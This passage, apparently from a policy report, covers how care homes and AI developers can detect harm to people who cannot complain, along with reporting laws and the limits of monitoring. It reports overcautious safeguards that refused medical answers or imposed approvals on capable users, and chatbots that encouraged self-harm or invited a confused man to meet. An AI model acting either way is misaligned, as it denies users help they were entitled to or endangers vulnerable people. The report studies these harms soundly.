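The home with the fall detector could ask, "Each quarter, how many residents who cannot use a call bell, and whose rooms have the new sensor, lie on the floor for more than 15 minutes after falling between 11 pm and 6 am?" It should ask the same question separately about residents who can use the bell.

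The number of incidents in a public database cannot by itself show how often AI harms people or how much of that harm goes unreported, because it depends on both of these and on how much people use AI. If a database gains ten incidents one year and 40 the next, use and the share of harms reported may both have doubled, with no change in the risk to each user. The database does prove that at least 40 harms occurred. Vaccine safety researchers have the same problem. According to *Enhancing Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, they cannot use America's voluntary reporting system alone to calculate the risk of a side effect, because they mostly do not know what share of cases is reported.

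Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure and harm separately. They prefer direct measurements, then combinations of partial data, then expert judgement. If the plausible range is more than a hundredfold, they give no estimate and treat that as a finding. They then compare two periods. For example, they call a problem "mitigating" if more people are exposed but the harm per exposure has fallen, and "escalating" if the harm per exposure is rising and exposure is not falling.

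Their main example is Americans who ask chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Working largely from OpenAI's published figures, they estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, but their number rose by two-thirds. The researchers classed the trend as mitigating, with a probability of only 59%. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found cases involving one person in 2024 and four in 2025 in the OECD's database.

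The database mostly records people who hurt themselves, whereas the estimate counts conversations, so the figures should differ. The estimate is also rough because OpenAI measured the share of bad responses in especially challenging conversations, and that share was probably lower in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when two periods are compared. But the data can't show a trend for people who never appear in it, because their count is zero in both periods.

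### Choosing a combination of methods

The table compares the four ways of finding harm without a complaint. Costs are rough, and the last column refers mainly to human care.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Blind spot | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect signs | Little to collect; perhaps an hour to look into each flag, and most flags may be false | Days for a home's own log; months for hospital data | Harm that changes nothing anyone measures | Moderate for bruises and hospital claims, weak for behaviour |
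| Asking relatives, care workers and advocates | About six minutes per interview, plus follow-up | Days to a month | People whom nobody knows well; harm that nobody connects with the system | Good in children's hospitals, thinner in care homes |
| Audits of records and logs | Up to 50 minutes of reading per file, shared between two reviewers | One month to several | Anything nobody recorded, including alerts that never sounded | Strong in hospitals for harm that is in the record |
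| Unannounced observation and simulated users | High per hour for visitors; low per conversation for simulated users | None for what the visitor sees, but months between visits | Brief or private events; real users who behave unlike simulated ones | Weak and mixed |

Audits have the strongest evidence behind them and, as *Design of a retrospective patient record study* notes, create almost no work for ward staff. They can also be sustained for years. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 650-bed Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 random records every month for four years. But the main weakness of an audit is that it misses harm the records leave out, and any indicator drawn from the same records misses it too. The best second method is therefore one that does not depend on those records, such as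 interviews or visits.

**A small deployer** can check almost everyone it is worried about. In the 60-bed home with the fall detector, 25 residents cannot use a call bell. Each month:

- staff note every resident they find on the floor, and whether an alert came first;
- somebody who did not choose the system interviews one informant about each of the 25, which takes about two and a half hours;
- two reviewers read five of the 25 files, so that they cover all of them every five months, which takes just over four hours in total;
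- a volunteer stages a fall on four different nights, which takes about two hours.

That is about nine hours a month, not counting follow-up. Even if all 48 staged falls in a year bring staff promptly, the failure rate could still be about 6%. The home will have too few incidents for capture-recapture, so it should pool its lists with those of other homes that use the same detector.

**A large deployer** needs a sample. Suppose a care group has 6,000 residents with voice assistants in their rooms, and 2,500 of them cannot complain. Each quarter, it could:

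1. write one monitoring question for the 2,500 and another for the other 3,500;
2. collect reports from relatives and staff, then close the list;
3. ask somebody outside the team that runs the assistants to draw 300 of the 2,500 and 100 of the others at random;
4. have two reviewers read each person's file and a sample of their logs, which takes at least 330 hours at 25 minutes per reader;
5. send a visitor without warning to 60 of the 300, also chosen at random, to look for harm that is missing from the files;
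6. estimate the total for each group in the way Doerfler and colleagues did, and add the two together.

If the reviewers find no harm in the 300 files, as many as 25 of the 2,500 residents could still have a recorded harm that nobody has noticed. If the 60 visits also reveal no harm, unrecorded harm could still affect nearly 5% of the residents, or about 120 people.

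## Deciding when to act, whom to tell and how far to watch

Finding a harm does not stop it. American hospitals investigated only about a third of the harms they had captured, in the cases where the outcome is known. Before it starts monitoring, an organisation should therefore decide who will respond to a signal and in what order:

1. Protect the person. Somebody examines them, arranges treatment and puts a human check in place of whatever may have failed. Nobody needs to know the cause first.
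2. Preserve the evidence. Somebody copies the alerts, conversation or decision, notes the software version and settings, and asks the supplier in writing not to delete or update anything.
3. Look for the same failure in other people, starting with those who could not have complained about it.
4. Tell the person, in whatever form they can follow, and a relative or advocate. If a relative chose the system or may have caused the harm, tell somebody else too.
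5. Notify the developer and the authorities.
6. Decide whether to suspend the system, and set a date for checking that the remedy worked. The manager who championed the purchase should not decide alone.

The first two steps are usually best taken within the same hour. A suspected crime or a danger to life warrants calling the police or an ambulance immediately, at any stage.

A developer that finds a dangerous conversation in its logs can control what the chatbot writes next, even though it cannot examine the user. If Meta had detected Thongbue Wongbandue's chat in time, it could have made the chatbot withdraw its invitation to meet and tell him it was a machine before anyone worked out whom to call.

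### How much evidence is enough

Suppose acting on a false alarm causes a loss of C, and acting on a real one prevents harm worth B. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above C/(B + C).

The threshold for acting is lower for people who cannot complain because their harm lasts longer. For example, a voice assistant may be frightening a resident at night. Suppose that removing it needlessly does 10 points of harm, because the resident may enjoy it, and that each frightening night does 5. A resident who can talk will probably complain within two days, so acting now prevents 10 points of harm and the threshold is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. A resident who cannot talk may stay frightened until the next monthly interview, 15 days away on average. Acting now then prevents 75 points of harm, and the threshold drops to 10/(75 + 10), or about 12%. The points are invented, but with any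 figures the threshold would be lower for the resident whose harm would otherwise last longer.

Silence is also weaker evidence that all is well when a resident cannot talk. Suppose a warning sign suggests a 20% chance of harm, and 60% of harmed residents who can talk would have mentioned it by now. If a resident who can talk has said nothing, the chance falls to about 9% (0.08/0.88), far below his threshold, and a care worker can ask him. For a resident who cannot talk, the chance stays at 20%, which is above her threshold of 12%.

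This argument supports acting early only in ways that are easy to undo. It does not support accusing a care worker on weak evidence or permanently taking away something a resident values. The standards below are a proposal.

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the person | A few minutes, perhaps some lost sleep | Any credible sign |
| Add a human check | Staff time, more disturbance | One unexplained failure |
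| Suspend the system for one person | That person loses its benefits | A probable fault, or one failure that could have killed |
| Suspend it for everyone | Everyone loses its benefits | The same failure in several people, or a fault in software they share |
| Accuse someone, or remove the system for good | A ruined reputation, or lasting loss of independence | An investigation with evidence from more than one source |

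Repeated false alarms can also make people respond more slowly or not at all. Staff who have hurried to nine empty rooms may walk to the next one, and after three needless calls a daughter may not answer the next call.

The most serious consequence of acting can be the loss of a system that works. If the 60-bed home switched off its fall detector and changed nothing else, residents would spend a total of 35 hours a month on the floor after its ten night-time falls, instead of about five. A home should therefore know how it would manage without a system before buying one. Contributors to the Alzheimer Europe report want human alternatives to remain available for the same reason. One recalled the back-up plans people used to have for power cuts and said, "Now there are no plans if the system breaks down."

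### A missed fall, from discovery to decision

At 6.10 on a Tuesday morning, a care worker in that home finds a man with advanced dementia on the floor beside his bed. He cannot say how long he has been there. She calls a nurse, who keeps him warm and still until an ambulance arrives, and the hospital confirms a broken hip. The manager does not know whether the fault affects one room or all of them, so that night she brings back rounds every two hours for everyone.

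By eight o'clock her deputy has copied the alert log. It contains no alert from the man's room, although the sensor was connected all night. The software had changed five days earlier. The deputy photographs the room, leaves the sensor plugged in and asks the supplier to keep the radar data.

That afternoon a volunteer slides slowly to the floor six times in rooms with the new version, and the sensors miss four of the slides. If the sensors still caught 85% of such falls, they would miss four or more by chance less than 1% of the time. The home's earlier monthly tests had included slow slides, so the sensors probably had not always missed them.

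Staff then check every resident for injuries since the update, beginning with the 25 who cannot use a call bell. A woman without visitors has a large bruise on her hip. On Saturday, someone had attributed it to fragile skin. Nobody can now tell whether she fell, so the deputy writes "could not tell" and asks for an independent advocate.

Before the tests are finished, the manager phones the man's daughter. She tells her that he may have lain there for up to seven hours, that the sensor raised no alarm, and that the manager does not yet know why. A nurse uses a photograph of the sensor to explain this to the man. The manager also reports the injury to the authorities and the failure to the developer. She asks which other homes have the new version, which could protect more people than anything else she does that day.

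She still has to decide whether to switch the detector off. Six tests are too few to establish the new detection rate, but suppose it is 50%.

| Option | Falls without an alert each month | Average wait after those falls | Total time on the floor each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it on, with rounds at 11 pm and 6 am | 5 | 3.5 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Switch it off and restore two-hourly rounds | 10 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
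| Leave it on and restore two-hourly rounds | 5 | 1 hour | 5 hours |

The faulty detector is worth keeping for now, as long as staff do the rounds as if it were not there. At a minute per room, the three extra rounds take three hours of staff time a night and will wake some residents. If the home cannot spare the time, it should at least visit the 25 on each round, which takes 75 minutes a night.

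When the developer supplies a correction, the home repeats the staged falls. Even 20 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of about 14%, so the extra rounds should continue after the correction arrives.

### Who must report what

Most legal duties to report harm begin only when somebody notices it. Many apply only if that person also suspects a particular cause. The table lists the main rules in force, or partly in force, in December 2026.

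| Rule | Who must do what | What somebody must notice first | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Developers and deployers must not supply or use such a system | That it distorts people's behaviour and is likely to harm them | In force since February 2025 |
| EU monitoring duty | Developers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how they perform | Nothing, in principle | Formally since August 2026, but with an unclear effect until December 2027 or August 2028 |
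| EU serious-incident duty | The same developers must report within 15 days, or ten after a death | The incident, and a likely link with the AI system | As above |
| US device reporting | Manufacturers must generally report within 30 days, and hospitals and nursing homes within ten working days | A death or serious injury that a medical device may have contributed to; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | In force |
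| New York and California chatbot laws | Companies must disclose that a companion is artificial and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | What the user writes | In force since November 2025 and January 2026 |
| US nursing home rules | Homes must report suspected abuse or neglect within two or 24 hours, depending on severity | An allegation or a suspicious injury | In force |
| English care rules | Care providers must notify the regulator of serious injuries and suspected abuse; councils must make enquiries | The injury, or a reason to suspect abuse or neglect | In force |

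The care rules are the most useful of these for people who cannot complain, because they do not require anyone to know that AI was involved. The American nursing home rules also cover suspicious injuries that nobody saw happen or that the resident cannot explain. In England, the Care Act 2014 requires a council to make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult with care needs is suffering abuse or neglect and cannot protect themselves, even if the person has not asked for help. But the American audits of falls and emergency visits found that homes sometimes fail to report even serious injuries.

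The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Nobody has to prove that the company intended these effects. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authorities, including a relative or a charity. Enforcement has barely begun. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the European Commission concluded in May that it was too early to assess how the prohibitions were working, and several countries had not yet appointed authorities.

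The Act's other main duties concern high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who gets public benefits and some AI in medical devices. A companion chatbot or transcription tool will often fall outside the category. In July 2026 the European Union published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the core rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This was partly because technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

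The amended *Article 113*, which sets the start dates, postpones the sections that define high-risk systems but not the chapter on monitoring and incidents. The duties to monitor and report have therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026 to a category whose definition does not yet apply. A developer could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. A cautious developer would report anyway, but with little guidance. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance on reporting serious incidents to apply from August 2026, but it had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that summer. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2027.

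Many systems will be exempt from the postponed requirements for longer. A developer that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the incident duty, the 15 days start when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. After a death, a suspected link with the system is enough to require a report. A developer may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If the home's night staff write only "found on floor" and nobody connects the broken hip with the sensor, the 15 days may never begin.

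Under the AI Act, the developer of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only breaches of fundamental rights. The developer reports injuries under the separate rules for medical devices.

The US has collected reports of medical device problems for decades, but its system captures AI failures poorly. Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports of safety problems with devices that use machine learning. Only 7% concerned the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as the rest. Babic and colleagues (2025) looked at reports on roughly 950 AI devices and judged the system inadequate for assessing their safety. A handful of products accounted for almost all the reports. Many failures of the other devices probably never reach the database, though those devices may simply fail very rarely. The system also generally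 doesn't cover transcription tools, companion chatbots or software that sets care hours, because they are generally not medical devices.

The chatbot laws would have done little to help Wongbandue, even if they had existed and covered him. New York requires companies to notify users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that the companion is not human. His chat was short and already had a notice, which did not help. California requires disclosure if a reasonable person would be misled, which is a poor test for a man confused by a stroke. Both laws also require companies to respond to suicidal thoughts, but he had expressed none.

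None of these rules requires a report for each smaller harm, such as a summary that omits a person's swallowing problem but has not led to choking. A deployer should still tell the developer about such failures, because only the developer can find out whether they also happen elsewhere.

### May a developer choose not to know?

If duties begin when somebody notices harm, a company has an incentive not to look. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this is wrong even if no user comes to harm. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants are in this position for three reasons:

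- They control the system's behaviour, memory and personality, which affect users' health, time and judgement.
- Users cannot inspect the training or monitoring, so they cannot protect themselves.
- Users come to rely on the developer as they share information and form habits or attachments.

Power and reliance are not enough, since an employer also has power over its staff. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange argues that it does so by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned. Disclaiming this undertaking in the terms of service does not cancel it.

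A fiduciary's duty of care includes gathering the information that competent judgement requires. Someone who reads their own conversation one message at a time can hardly notice a change that takes months, but a developer can detect it in data from many users. A developer that could detect such a pattern but does not try has therefore failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange wants developers to monitor for gradual as well as sudden harm and to have written plans for responding to it. If a company says monitoring is impossible or too expensive, outsiders with access to its data and cost estimates should be able to check the claim and publish their findings.

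Lange acknowledges that this duty also gives the developer "a form of power over the user", because the developer must observe people more closely to detect what they cannot. The danger is greater if the company profits from keeping people engaged, since it could use a tool built to detect loneliness to keep lonely people talking. Lange's duty of loyalty would forbid this, and the paper recommends separating the staff responsible for engagement from those whose decisions affect users' welfare.

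The argument is a moral one, and courts need not accept it. It also assumes that users chose the system, which a care home resident with a radar in the ceiling did not. Lange explicitly leaves institutions and relationships of dependency unresolved. One could argue that the duty is stronger here because the resident cannot leave. But it might then fall mainly on the care home, which decided to install the radar and controls how staff use it.

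According to Lange, a company that encrypts conversations to protect users' privacy legitimately limits what it must detect, while one that encrypts them to avoid finding out about harm evades its duty. This distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because a company may have both reasons and will record the more acceptable one. A more practical test is whether the company has other ways to discover harm, such as tests with invented users, volunteers who share their logs, or interviews with relatives.

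### What users with cognitive impairment object to

In the interview study by Meng and colleagues, people with cognitive impairment described safeguards built into the AI systems they used. Some systems refused to give firm medical answers, while others required a relative's approval, ended long conversations or warned that they were recording. Doctors and relatives mostly valued these measures. One doctor was relieved to see uncertainty stated in a system's answer.

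Many users saw them differently. One man with mild impairment objected to consulting his family about matters he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another wanted a general idea about his health but kept being told to see a doctor. A woman said the extra steps, approvals and time limits had become a burden, because she used to be able to finish the tasks alone.

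Recording can also reduce the evidence that monitoring collects. One man said he did not dare to say everything because the system told him it was recording. An auditor would not see what he held back, and he had lost a place to say it. Hiding the recording would avoid this problem but deceive him. Another man found the notice unsettling because he did not understand what recording meant.

Accounts of people with severe impairment included almost no objections, but this does not mean that the safeguards suited them. Some may have been unable to object. As a group, they used AI less often and for simpler tasks, and carers pressed many of the buttons, which could also explain the lack of objections. The study cannot establish which explanation is right because none of them spoke for themselves in it.

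A person's objections at an early stage are important evidence of what they may want later, but somebody should keep checking whether they still apply, because wishes can change. One man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry, but that it now suited him.

The study did not measure whether the safeguards prevented harm. It recruited people through hospitals and community health centres, so it probably missed chatbot users who have no contact with services. Its strongest evidence is about the burdens that safeguards place on people who can still describe those burdens.

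Meng and colleagues propose adjusting safeguards to the person, for example by relaxing approvals for someone who consistently makes sound decisions. But to do this automatically, a system would have to observe people's pauses, mistakes and frustration, so people could be watched more closely to earn more freedom. Asking people directly, and letting them change the settings for low-risk matters, avoids much of this problem.

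### Limits on watching

The relevant chapter heading in the Alzheimer Europe report calls for preventing exploitation, but adds "don't wrap me in cotton wool either". The report's contributors accept monitoring if it respects autonomy and consent, and warn that inadequate safeguards also leave people exposed. Some would give up a little safety for independence, while others would choose more protection. Lange accepts that privacy, encryption, consent and collecting no more data than necessary limit the duty to look for harm. He also argues that a developer may not redesign an assistant around the developer's own idea of what is good for a user without that user's authority, unless the law or safety requires it. A company that notices signs of confusion in a user would therefore need a strong reason to restrict that person's account, and should offer them a choice where possible.

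Random audits intrude on more people than their size suggests. In the care group that checks 300 of 2,500 residents each quarter, every resident has a 12% chance of being chosen each time and about a 40% chance over a year (1 − 0.88⁴). Reviewers may read two weeks of private conversations, mostly from people whom nobody has harmed. The group should therefore start with the least intrusive method that could answer the question:

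1. Count alerts, repeated questions or other events without reading any conversations.
2. Let software search conversations for specific dangers and report only totals.
3. Allow a named reviewer to read the relevant part of one person's log, because of a warning sign or a properly drawn sample.
4. Use live monitoring or a camera only for a serious suspicion, in one place and for a fixed period.

Reviewers should not include the person's own care workers, and the system should record every time anyone opens a log. Reviewers should delete copies they no longer need. A sign that someone might die can justify skipping a level.

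If people can make their own decisions, whoever introduces a system should ask them in advance what they would allow. A specific question, such as "May a nurse read what you say to the speaker if you seem unwell?", is easier to answer than a general consent form. In England and Wales, a relative's signature alone is not enough to decide for someone who lacks capacity. Whoever makes the best-interests decision must also consider the person's past wishes and present reactions, such as repeatedly unplugging the speaker or covering the sensor.

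Since July 2026, the EU's AI Act has exceptionally allowed developers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as diagnoses, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain harmful biases. A supplier could use this exception to check whether a system works worse for people with dementia, for example by comparing how often it misses falls among residents with and without the condition. The supplier must show that other data, including anonymous or synthetic data, would not be enough, and must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The exception does not give suppliers general permission to read residents' conversations, and for most systems the Act does not require them to make such checks using sensitive data.
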